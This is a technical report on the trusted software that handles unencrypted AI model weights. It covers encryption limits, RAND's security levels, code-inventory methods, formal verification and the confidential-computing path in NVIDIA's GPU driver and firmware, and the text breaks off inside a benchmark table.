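# Software that handles plaintext model weights in AI training and inference

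## How software comes to hold unencrypted model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A language model computes each new piece of text by multiplying its input by those numbers, layer after layer. Developers who keep a model private can encrypt its weights on disk and on the network, but a processor needs the unencrypted values to do the multiplication. While the model runs, memory therefore holds a decrypted copy (the *plaintext weights*) that the programs doing the arithmetic can read, as can the operating system and firmware underneath them. Anyone who wants the weights to stay secret has to trust all of that software, along with the tools that built and installed it. An *inference node*, a server that holds finished weights and uses them to answer requests, does simpler work than a *training cluster*, the linked servers,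 storage and network on which a model learns its weights. How much less software an inference node could run with is an open question.

Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good worked example because Meta described its training run in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model's weights are public, so nobody needs to guard them. It has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers, which take up 810 GB at 2 bytes per parameter.

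A thief who copies a model's unencrypted weights avoids nearly all the cost of creating the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but might infer it from the structure of the weights. Once the thief can run the model, no one else can monitor or restrict what it does.

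### Why encryption leaves a decrypted copy

Encryption at rest protects a stored file, and encryption in transit protects it as it travels over a network. Both are routine, and RAND expects them even of the least protected systems. Neither works during computation, because well-encrypted weights look like random numbers, and multiplying an input by them gives a meaningless result. For this reason, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats full decryption as a requirement of inference.

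In principle, fully homomorphic encryption could let software use model weights without decrypting them. A server can add and multiply encrypted numbers to get an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. CKKS, a scheme well suited to language models, supports addition, multiplication and rotation of packed vectors. Programmers must approximate all other operations with polynomials, and after a limited number of multiplications, a ciphertext needs a computationally intensive refresh.

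Inference on encrypted data is getting faster, but it is still far slower than inference on unencrypted data. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave the first demonstration of encrypted prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The prefill took 43 seconds. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a prompt of 128 private tokens in 21.6 seconds on eight workstation GPUs and 25.3 seconds on eight NVIDIA H100s. Without encryption, the same prompt takes about 2 trillion operations, which a single H100 can do in milliseconds. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 is also the largest model tested in *Cachemir* (2026), another such system.

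Memory is as much of an obstacle as time. Jayashankar and colleagues put the memory requirement for the 8-billion model at 112 TB, about 7,000 times the 16 GB its weights occupy at 2 bytes each. They then cut it about a hundredfold by compression. If the requirement grew only in proportion to the parameter count, Llama 3 405B would still need around 57 TB after compression, the entire memory of roughly 700 H100s.

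These systems also protect the user's query, not the weights. In Cerium the server holds the weights in plaintext, and TurboFHE takes them as plaintext constants. Encrypting the weights too would turn every multiplication by a weight into a product of two ciphertexts, which needs a computationally heavy extra step that multiplying by a plaintext does not. It would presumably also rule out the hundredfold compression, which relies on regularities in the encoded plaintext. For now, then, running a model of 405 billion parameters still requires a decrypted copy of the weights.

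### One set of weights from training to inference

Meta's job scheduler, MAST, started training by placing the work on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, eight to a server. The model was too large for one H100's 80 GB of memory, so the training program, built on the PyTorch framework, divided it among GPUs. In the main configuration, the program split each layer's matrices eight ways within a server and divided the layers into 16 stages. Each working copy of the model therefore took 128 GPUs, with about 6.3 GB of weights on each. The full cluster could run 128 of these groups at once, each on different data, so by this arithmetic it held about 128 plaintext copies of the model during every training step.

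To stay in sync, the groups combined their results after each step and reassembled the updated weights from fragments spread across the cluster. Exchanges like these, which involve many GPUs at once, are called *collective operations*. Meta ran them with NCCLX, its fork of NVIDIA's NCCL library, over a network that uses *remote direct memory access* (RDMA). RDMA lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU.

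Hardware at this scale fails often. Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory. To avoid starting over, the training program regularly saved a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume. Each GPU wrote between 1 MB and 4 GB per checkpoint to Tectonic, Meta's distributed file system, which offered 240 PB of storage across 7,500 servers. At its sustained speed of 2 TB per second, Tectonic could store 810 GB in less than half a second. Meta wanted to save checkpoints more often to lose less work after a crash, but each checkpoint is another full copy of the model to protect.

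Finished weights usually pass through conversion software before anyone serves them. For example, Neural Magic (2024) published a version of the 405B model for the inference server vLLM that uses 8 bits per parameter instead of 16. Software that does this conversion reads every weight and writes a new file about half the size. A loader then copies the file from storage through CPU memory to the GPUs, decrypting it on the way if the developer stores it encrypted.

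With 16-bit weights, the model does not fit in the 640 GB of GPU memory in one eight-GPU server, so Meta ran inference on 16 GPUs in two servers. The layers were divided between the two servers, and each server split its matrices among its own GPUs. The GPU code that multiplies the matrices reads the weights for every token, but nothing changes them during inference. Inference servers therefore do not need software to write weights back to storage, which a training cluster needs throughout the run. Inference also used only two servers, while training used about 2,000.

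### Trusted code and its three classes

The *trusted computing base* (TCB) is the hardware and software whose failure could break a stated security property. Here that property is the secrecy of the weights, so a component that can crash the server but cannot read the weights is outside the TCB.

The trusted computing base (TCB) includes three kinds of software. A *direct handler*, such as PyTorch, reads, copies or computes on plaintext weights in normal operation. A *privileged component* doesn't normally use the weights but has the access rights to read them. One example is the hypervisor, which divides a physical server into virtual machines and, on an ordinary server, can read the memory of all of them. *Upstream code* consists of the build tools, installers and updaters that can change the other two kinds of software. For example, someone who controls a compiler can plant a backdoor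 in a program that runs on a machine holding weights, even if the compiler itself never runs on such a machine.

Upstream code is easy to overlook because it usually runs before the weights arrive. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the build environment an especially rewarding target, and cite a 2016 conference talk showing that developers of protected programs had downloaded their build tools over an unencrypted connection. The remedy they prefer is a fully reproducible build, in which several parties independently compile the same source and compare the results bit for bit.

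A component's place in the trusted computing base (TCB) depends on the system's configuration as well as on the program. A file system that stores plaintext checkpoints is a direct handler. If the training program encrypts each checkpoint first, the file system is no longer in the TCB, but the service that keeps the decryption key is, along with every administrator account that can edit the rules for releasing the key.

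### Confidential computing and the two ways to deliver weights

*Confidential computing* is designed to reduce how much software can access the decrypted copy of the weights, which must still exist. The processor sets up a *trusted execution environment* (also called an enclave), a region whose memory even the operating system outside cannot read and in which debugging features are off. When the region is a whole virtual machine, it is called a *confidential virtual machine*, or CVM.

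Isolation would do little to protect the weights if an attacker could swap in a different program, so the hardware also provides *attestation*: it hashes the loaded firmware and software and signs the hashes with a key rooted in the chip. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave sends the signed hashes and a newly generated public key to a key management service. If the hashes match those of the approved software, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only that enclave can decrypt it.

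A valid attestation report identifies the code that is running but is not evidence that the code is sound. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) states that inference inside the enclave operates on unencrypted weights, and the white paper lists flaws in the Linux kernel, Docker and PyTorch among the dangers there. An old enclave version with a known vulnerability is just as dangerous if the key service still accepts its hashes.

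Most of the computation happens on an accelerator such as a GPU, which is physically separate from the CPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deliver the weights to accelerators that have their own enclave.

With a single enclave, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, so software on the CPU passes along encrypted data that it cannot read. The operating system, the hypervisor, Python and the serving program can delay or lose the weights but cannot disclose them, which removes almost all CPU software from the inventory. This protection holds only if the accelerator also controls which programs run on it. Otherwise, the host could load a GPU program that copies the weights out. The white paper lists such sideloading among the flaws to guard against. The accelerator's firmware and its approved programs remain in the TCB.

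In the two-enclave design, the CPU and the accelerator each have an enclave. Software in the CPU enclave decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them under a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them to the accelerator. NVIDIA's H100 works this way. The plaintext weights are temporarily in CPU memory, so the inventory includes all software in the CPU enclave. If that enclave is a confidential virtual machine (CVM), this means a complete guest operating system, the GPU driver, and the serving program's Python packages. The hypervisor and the host operating system are excluded, provided the isolation holds.

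Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a weaker arrangement for accelerators without an enclave, in which the CPU's enclave treats the accelerator as an extension of itself. The weights then cross to the accelerator unencrypted, and they warn in the white paper that this approach "is not airtight".

### RAND's security levels

How much a developer should trim the trusted computing base (TCB) depends on the expected attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels, each including the measures of the levels below it.

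| Level | Attackers it should hold off | Examples of what RAND asks of software |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A look at a program's security reputation before adoption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Secure development practices; logs of all interactions with code that can access weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Minimal external code near the weights; two-person approval of sensitive changes |
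| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing with audited, signed code; a list of permitted applications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Only software built in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

RAND says it offers these as benchmarks for calibration, not as a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

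Substantial requirements for code that accesses the weights begin at SL3. This code should have a small attack surface, allow only simple forms of access, and use as little outside code as possible, all of it well established. Authorised staff should work through interfaces that make copying the weights hard, or on systems that limit how much data can leave. At SL4, the enclave may run only code that reviewers have specified and audited in advance, and that code may only decrypt the weights, run inference and output the model's response. RAND also wants the full dependency tree checked independently, because the supply-chain specification it relies on, SLSA, covers how a package was built but not that package's own dependencies.

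RAND expected that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict SL4 review because of their many dependencies, and that securing them or building a replacement in-house would take a very significant effort. For SL5, RAND proposed moving production inference into purpose-built, tamper-proof devices that can run or fine-tune a model but have no way to output its weights. RAND knew of no such device and doubted that initial training would be feasible inside one, so training would stay on general-purpose machines in a network cut off from the outside world.

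## Counting trusted code with line counts, dependency graphs and bills of materials

RAND's request for minimal code near the weights is hard to check without measuring how much code there is. An engineer can count source lines, trace the dependencies between packages, or list the components and their suppliers in a *software bill of materials* (SBOM). These methods can give very different pictures of what a developer has to trust in the same program.

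### What a line count includes

seL4, a small operating-system kernel, has several published sizes. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, from the research group behind the kernel, gives 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly in 2009, when the group first proved the kernel correct. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out 1,200 lines of boot code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the current kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines. None of these figures is wrong. They differ in date and in what they leave out.

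Larger programs leave more room for disagreement. A count may or may not include comments, blank lines, tests, headers that a script generates, and drivers for hardware the machine lacks. It also matters which stage of a program's life the count describes:

- *Lines in the repository* are everything the developers store.
- *Lines compiled* are those that the build settings select for one kind of machine.
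- *Code loaded* is what ends up in memory when the program starts or later calls for a library.
- *Code executed* is what the processor runs on a particular workload.

Loaded code best matches the trusted computing base (TCB). A count of executed code is too low, because an attacker who takes over a program can often make it run functions it never calls in normal operation. Machine-learning frameworks load much code that a given job never runs. Repository counts are the easiest to find, but they are too high. None of the four counts includes the compiler, although it is upstream code. GCC, which compiles seL4, has hundreds of thousands of lines.

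The largest figure in circulation counts the lines in a code repository. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that leading AI labs' codebases can include "up to billions of lines of code". The figure seems to come from an article the proposal links to, *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, which says Google's repository held about 2 billion lines in 9 million source files as of January 2015.

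That repository held the vast majority of Google's software, whatever its purpose. The figure also predates today's large language models and describes one company. It supports the claim that a firm that owns an AI lab can have billions of lines of code, but it doesn't estimate how much code can reach a model's weights. Such a count would also soon be out of date. In 2014, Google's developers and automated tools changed about 15 million lines a week, roughly the article's figure for the size of the entire Linux kernel.

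Outsiders can't count the lines of code in a closed binary, a program whose supplier publishes no source. They can only examine the file's size, its symbols (the names of functions that it offers to other programs or needs from them) and its hash in an attestation report. Size is a weak substitute for a line count because GPU libraries often contain the same routine compiled for several generations of chip, and data tables make a file bigger without adding any logic. Suppliers can strip out most of the symbols. The hash identifies the file exactly but doesn't show how much code it contains.

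### Following dependencies down to native code

A dependency graph has a node for each package and an arrow from it to every package it needs. A program's developers choose its direct dependencies, which bring in indirect ones that often nobody on the team has looked at. The indirect ones matter just as much for secrecy, because libraries in one process normally share its memory. A library that only formats dates can read any weights held there, so it is a privileged component by the definitions used here.

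Shared dependencies make it easy to miscount code. Suppose packages B and C both need D. A dependency tree shows D twice, although the program may load it only once. If B and C need different versions of D, the build often fails, and some package systems avoid the failure by installing both. Google dealt with such conflicts by keeping a single version of each library for the whole company.

A more serious error is to count only the Python packages that a project declares, which Python's package manager records. A Python package can contain compiled C++ or GPU code that loads more libraries by name while the program runs, and the declared dependencies may omit all of this. To find these *native libraries*, an auditor has to read the list of required libraries inside each binary and then check which libraries a running process loads. This method still misses statically linked libraries, because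 the build tool copies them into the program's own file.

Even a complete dependency graph doesn't show how much code each package contains, because a package of 50 lines and one of 5 million are each a single node.

### What an SBOM records and what the law requires

An SBOM lists software components in a machine-readable file. The two main formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation originally developed to track licences, and CycloneDX, which comes from the security foundation OWASP. Both can record each component's name, version, supplier, hash and dependencies. When someone discloses a flaw in a library, an operator with good SBOMs can quickly find the machines that have that library.

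Neither format requires the writer to state what a component is allowed to do, so a kernel driver with access to all memory and a library that draws progress bars can have similar entries. CycloneDX has optional fields for the data that flows into and out of a service, but someone has to work out and enter those flows. An SBOM's contents also depend on when the tool runs. An SBOM made from source code may list packages that the build drops and miss libraries that the program loads later.

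The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, set the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM) in 2021 under an executive order on cybersecurity. An SBOM should give each component's supplier, name, version, any other unique identifier and its dependency relationships, along with the SBOM's author and a timestamp. It should cover at least the top-level dependencies, in enough detail to trace the others, and identify any components whose further dependencies the author doesn't know.

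This defines an SBOM but does not require software companies in general to produce one. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew its government-wide rules on security attestations from software suppliers and let agencies decide whether to ask for SBOMs in their contracts. A statute does require makers of internet-capable medical devices to give one to the Food and Drug Administration.

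From December 11, 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers "at the very least" the top-level dependencies. They need not publish it, but regulators can ask to see it. The requirement applies to products on the EU market, so it would cover a GPU driver sold there but probably not a serving program that an AI developer writes and runs only in-house. Covering the in-house program would take a voluntary scheme, such as the supplier inventories in a draft standard for RAND's SL5.

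### One small program counted three ways

A hypothetical program, *serve*, loads a model and answers requests. Its developers chose two open-source libraries: *reader*, which parses incoming requests, and *accel*, which passes matrix multiplications to the GPU. To do so, *accel* uses a closed-source library called *fastmath*.

| Component | Lines in repository | Lines compiled | Machine code loaded | Lines executed in a test |
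|---|---|---|---|---|
| *serve* | 3,000 | 1,800 | 0.1 MB | 900 |
| *reader* | 20,000 | 6,000 | 0.4 MB | 1,500 |
| *accel* | 8,000 | 5,000 | 0.3 MB | 2,000 |
| *fastmath* | unknown | unknown | 40 MB | unknown |
| Total | 31,000 + unknown | 12,800 + unknown | 40.8 MB | 4,400 + unknown |

The developer could truthfully report 31,000, 12,800 or 4,400 lines of open code. All three figures omit *fastmath*, which makes up 98% of the loaded machine code and does the arithmetic on the weights.

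The dependency graph has four nodes and three arrows. But if *accel* loads *fastmath* by name at run time, the package manager's graph has only three nodes and two arrows. An auditor who also traces lower-level dependencies will add the C library, the GPU driver and the operating-system kernel.

A full SBOM lists *fastmath* with its supplier and version, and marks its contents as unknown. An SBOM that meets only the EU minimum can list just *reader* and *accel*, because *fastmath* is not a top-level dependency. Neither document would show that *reader* is the part most exposed to attack. *reader* never needs the weights, but it parses text from strangers in the same process that loads them, so a memory error in *reader* could expose the weights.

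### Do fewer lines mean fewer exploitable flaws?

Heiser cites a rule of thumb of 1 to 3 bugs per 1,000 lines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching, and found 11 bugs in 6,657 lines, or about 1.7 per 1,000, which is within that range. The seL4 team found 160 bugs in 8,700 lines of C, or about 18 per 1,000. The code was new and few people had run it. Of those bugs, 144 were found only during verification, so the number of known bugs evidently depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them.

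Most bugs would not help someone steal model weights. By the rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, a kernel of 20 million lines would contain 20,000 to 60,000 bugs, but Heiser estimates that Linux has only about 10 critical exploits a year. The main objection to ranking software by size is that whether a bug matters depends on what the faulty code can access and who can send it input.

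The nearest thing to a direct test is *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018), which assesses how severe critical Linux vulnerabilities would have been on a system built around a *microkernel*. A microkernel keeps only a minimum of code in the processor's privileged mode and runs drivers, file systems and networking as separate processes. A co-author's blog post, *microkernels really do improve security* (microkerneldude, 2018), gives the breakdown. A design based on the seL4 microkernel would have eliminated 45 of the exploits (40%), limited another 19 (17%) to interrupting a service, and left 43 (38%) serious but no longer critical.

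These are judgments about a system that nobody attacked, and Heiser has worked on seL4 for years. The study also supports the objection at least as much as the original claim. A microkernel system still needs drivers and a network stack, so its total line count may not fall much, but fewer of those lines have access to everything. A small kernel is not enough for security either, since Heiser notes critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels.

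Line counts are most informative for comparing programs that do the same job with the same access. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has a 569-line driver for an Ethernet controller whose Linux driver has 4,775 lines. Other things being equal, the shorter driver is easier to audit. But LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, which adds a lot of code to the system but prevents that code from compromising the rest of it.

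### How much code can be proved correct

*Formal verification* replaces an estimate of the remaining bugs with a computer-checked mathematical proof that code meets a specification. For seL4, the proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on the kernel itself and the rest on tools and research. The proof was 200,000 lines long and has since grown to more than a million. Heiser adds that effort rises with the square of the specification's size. This much work was worthwhile only for very small and widely reused programs.

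AI has sharply reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, with AI agents writing the proofs, finished verifying xv6 in 102 days, including the time to build their framework. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

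The guarantee covers only 239 fuzz-test entry points, small programs that feed arbitrary input to part of a library. For any input under 64 MB, the program exits without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). This holds for single-threaded RISC-V programs with a fixed memory budget, on a model of Linux. Other bugs may remain in the same libraries.

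A month later, Google DeepMind verified security properties of the reference software for the Signal messaging protocol, working on its machine code (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). According to a news report quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, the project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities, though the system detected known flaws in old versions.

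| Software | Code covered | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines, compiled to 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| 123 libraries (2026) | 239 fuzz-test entry points | 180 million | A few weeks |
| Signal (2026) | Handshake and message-key code | 6.5 million | Four weeks |

In the *High Voltage* project, the companies Galois and Math, Inc. are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel, a smaller target that is closer to the software on a server. The code performs the handshake of WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network connections. The two companies, with funding from a RAND center, are using different proof tools and plan to publish either a proof or an account of what stopped them. Galois has not reported an outcome on its project page.

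Proofs also have a trusted base. A small checker validates the 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal, so nobody needs to read them, but people must trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, more than twice the size of seL4. Verifying the compiled binary removes the compiler from that base. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof of this kind for a complete program on x86, which is far more common in practice than RISC-V.

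For a machine that holds weights, what has been proved about the code matters as much as how much code there is. The xv6 proof does not rule out one process leaking data to another. seL4 does have a confidentiality proof, but it applies only to a single processor core, whereas a GPU server has dozens, and it does not cover leaks through timing. All of these projects concern code that runs on a CPU, not on a GPU.

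## NVIDIA's GPU driver and firmware

On NVIDIA hardware, weights reach the GPU through NVIDIA's software. Some of it runs inside the serving program, some in the operating-system kernel, and some on small processors in the GPU. A developer can replace PyTorch with a simpler program, but that program will normally still need the driver. This code is hard to remove from the trusted computing base (TCB) of both training clusters and inference nodes.

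### How a weight matrix reaches the GPU

One of the larger matrices in Llama 3 405B has 16,384 by 53,248 entries and takes up 1.74 GB at 2 bytes per entry. When Meta split the model's matrices among a server's eight GPUs, each GPU received a 218 MB slice of this one. To load a slice, the serving program reads it into CPU memory and calls the *CUDA runtime*, NVIDIA's library for general-purpose computing on GPUs. The runtime passes the call to the *user-mode driver*, another NVIDIA library in the same process.

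The user-mode driver writes commands into a buffer and signals the GPU to fetch them. It doesn't need the operating system for each copy, because the *kernel-mode driver* has already reserved GPU memory for the program and opened a channel for its commands. A *copy engine*, a GPU unit that moves data, then reads the slice from CPU memory and writes it to GPU memory.

Programs can also use *unified virtual memory* (UVM), a single address space for the CPU and the GPU. A separate kernel module, the UVM driver, then moves data between the two memories. The *GPU System Processor* (GSP), a small processor on the GPU, handles initialisation and resource management and takes requests from the kernel-mode driver.

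| Part | Where it runs | Source code | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA runtime | Serving process | Closed | Direct handler |
| User-mode driver | Serving process | Closed | Direct handler |
| Kernel-mode driver | Operating-system kernel | Open | Privileged component |
| UVM driver | Operating-system kernel | Open | Direct handler if the weights are in unified memory, otherwise privileged |
| GSP firmware | GPU | Closed | Privileged component |
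| Copy engines | GPU hardware | Closed design | Direct handler |

NVIDIA has opened the kernel code, which has power over the weights but mostly doesn't handle them, and has kept closed the libraries that handle the weights on every copy. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University ran into this division when they tried to trace data through the driver for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They could add logging to the open kernel modules, but CUDA moved data almost entirely through the closed libraries, where that logging could not capture it.

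### The size of the driver and its firmware

When NVIDIA published the source of its Linux kernel modules in May 2022, the repository held about a million lines, roughly a hundred times the size of seL4. That count is too high for most servers because it includes display code that a machine without a monitor doesn't need. It is also only a rough guide to a current installation, because the driver has gone through more than four years of releases since then. An auditor can recount the open modules for the exact release in use.

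The source lines of the closed parts can't be counted. NVIDIA ships the main GSP firmware, called the resource manager, with the driver as a signed binary of tens of megabytes, and publishes no line count for it. The number of commands it accepts gives some idea of its scope. Gu and colleagues extracted the encodings of 1,588 commands from NVIDIA's software development kit and used them to decode the requests that the kernel-mode driver sent to the GSP. By comparison, Linux offers ordinary programs around 400 system calls.

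The million open lines do not include the firmware, which does much of the work that a driver would otherwise do on the CPU. The open modules therefore work only on GPUs that have a GSP. This arrangement shrinks the code in the operating-system kernel, but the firmware still has access to the GPU's memory, and outsiders cannot read its source.

AMD's Linux driver looks much larger, at several million lines, a noticeable share of the whole kernel source. Much of it is header files that AMD generates from its hardware designs, listing the names and addresses of registers for many generations of GPU. These definitions add almost nothing to the compiled driver except where other code uses them. The raw totals are therefore a poor measure of which vendor's driver contains more logic or more bugs. They also exclude the closed firmware that both vendors' GPUs load.

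*Nova*, a smaller, open alternative driver for NVIDIA hardware, is being written in Rust, and Linux developers accepted its first parts in 2025. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that C allows, such as using memory after the program has released it, except in sections that a programmer marks as unsafe. Nova can stay small because it relies on the GSP firmware for most hardware management.

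Switching to Nova would reduce the trusted code on the CPU but leave the firmware unchanged. It would also require a user-mode driver that works with Nova, and NVIDIA builds its closed CUDA driver for its own kernel module. For nodes that run CUDA, Nova is so far more an indication of how small the kernel part of the driver could become than a replacement for it.

### What changes in confidential mode

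On an ordinary server, a host administrator can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory over PCIe, the link between the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with the H100 to block this access. In confidential mode, the GPU keeps weights and other sensitive data in a part of its memory that the host cannot read, called the *Compute Protected Region*. The GPU is paired with a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on an AMD or Intel processor, and all traffic between them over PCIe should be encrypted or signed.

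NVIDIA describes the parts responsible for this only in outline. Gu and colleagues pieced together their roles from driver code, patents, a conference talk and the traffic they could intercept:

- The *Foundation Security Processor* (FSP) starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the GSP's firmware.
- The GSP agrees on encryption keys with the kernel-mode driver, in addition to its usual management work.
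- *SEC2*, a security processor, sets up the protected region, signs attestation reports, erases memory that programs have released, and verifies commands. It can decrypt data but not encrypt it.

It is uncertain whether the FSP or SEC2 handles attestation and switches on confidential mode. An NVIDIA talk credited the FSP with both jobs, while the company's patents assign them to SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. For an inventory, the firmware of both therefore counts in full. The division of labour is also changing. Driver code suggests that on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, SEC2 can start the GSP as well.

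*Secure boot* is the procedure by which each stage checks the next before starting it. For the H100, it goes roughly as follows:

1. The FSP's built-in boot code authenticates the FSP's firmware. On boards that have a separate security controller made by Microchip, that controller checks it too.
2. The kernel-mode driver unpacks two GSP firmware images into unprotected memory and sends the FSP the first image's address, hashes and signatures.
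3. The FSP copies the first image, verifies its signature and lets it run.
4. The first image copies the second, the resource manager, into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it.
5. The GSP and the kernel-mode driver establish a shared secret, from which they derive all the keys for traffic over PCIe.

An attacker on the host could alter the images while they are in unprotected memory, but the altered images should fail the signature check.

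Software in the CVM can ask the GPU for an attestation report before sending it any weights. The report has 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, and the GPU signs it with a key derived from a secret in the chip. The certificates involved lead back to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifying software asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them, then compares the hashes with reference values from another NVIDIA service. NVIDIA therefore supplies the chip, the firmware, the driver and the list of acceptable hashes, and every node that relies on the check depends on NVIDIA's build and signing systems.

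### Keys and staging buffers

The H100 has eight logical copy engines for protected transfers. Each engine has two keys for ordinary programs and two for the kernel, one for each direction of transfer, so the eight engines use 32 keys. The GSP and SEC2 use six more keys each, for a total of 44, the figure Gu and colleagues gave in their conference slides. A counter that changes with every message stops an attacker from replaying old ciphertext.

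The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory directly, and the CPU can't read the GPU's protected region, so data passing between them has to go through a *staging buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that both of them and the host can access. The sender encrypts or signs the data before putting it there. To send a slice of weights, software in the CVM would encrypt it and write the ciphertext to the buffer. A copy engine would then fetch the ciphertext, check that nobody had changed it, and decrypt it into the protected region.

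Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the CPU-side encryption runs in OpenSSL, a widely used open-source cryptography library. While copying 8.25 GiB from a GPU, they recorded 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption code, covering 8.44 GiB. OpenSSL is therefore also part of the code that handles plaintext weights.

Confidential mode thus removes the host's software from the TCB but keeps all of NVIDIA's. The kernel-mode driver runs in the CVM, where it can still configure the GPU and also holds the keys. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the CVM also defeats the GPU's protection.

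### What a hostile host can still see

Gu and colleagues tested how well the protection withstands an attacker who controls the host. Their server had two 84-core AMD EPYC 9634 processors and eight H100s, but they gave each CVM only one GPU because the server's confidential mode did not support several at once. One CVM ran Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4 with NVIDIA driver 550.54.15, and the other ran Ubuntu 22.04 with driver 570.86.15.

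The first test measured how much of the GPU's control interface the host could still read. A program read the full 16 MB range of register addresses four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in all. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value and 80.25% returned an error. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error, but 1,042 locations still returned other values.

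NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the GPU. Most of them have no public documentation, so outsiders can't tell whether all 1,042 need to be readable or whether any of them reveal something useful. The scan covered only reads, so it did not test what the host could change by writing to those addresses.

The researchers then identified six data paths between the CVM and the GPU, and checked each for anything the host could learn or alter.

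| Data path | What it carries | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management requests and replies | Message headers and queue positions are in plaintext, and an attacker may be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Data that the kernel-mode driver reads or writes | The time a transfer takes can hint at its size |
| GPU memory faults | Encrypted reports of invalid memory accesses | The host can see when the GPU logs a new fault |
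| Unified virtual memory | Data and commands from the UVM driver | Parts of SEC2's command queue are unprotected |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase released memory | The orders are readable, and an attacker can tamper with the signal that reports completion |
| CUDA | Weights, user data and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The first five paths leak the context of the data more than the data itself. For example, the host can see when the driver sends commands to the GSP, but the contents of those commands stay encrypted. On the path for memory transfers, the team logged 4,394 transfers over the life of a CVM. Transfers of up to 256 bytes took about the same time whatever their size, while those of 4,096 bytes took substantially longer. Measuring these times may reveal something about the GPU's activity, but that is far from recovering 810 GB of weights.

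The unprotected queues and signals are more worrying because they could let an attacker interfere. In the unified-memory path, a changed queue entry might point SEC2 at the attacker's commands. SEC2's signature check may still reject them, and Gu and colleagues present this as a possibility, not a working attack. In the scrubbing path, a false completion signal could in principle make the driver treat memory as clean while it still holds old data. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed metadata and hiding the timing differences.

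CUDA is the most important path for keeping weights secret, but the team could not assess it. They saw the user-mode driver collect keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, which fits the design described above, but they call their account of how CUDA protects weights on the way to the GPU "reasoned speculation". Measurements by Asad and Grunseid make that account more plausible by showing that bulk copies go through an encryption library. The measurements don't show that everything sensitive does, and Asad and Grunseid did not set out to test security.

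Gu and colleagues' results also come from one GPU. A model the size of Llama 3 405B needs many GPUs, so someone would also have to examine the links between them.

### The cost in speed

A developer who finds confidential mode too slow will leave it off, and the host's software then stays in the TCB. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs and two Intel processors. They ran each workload with confidential computing on and then off, using the same machine and disks.

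| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, with tuned software | About 1.5% |
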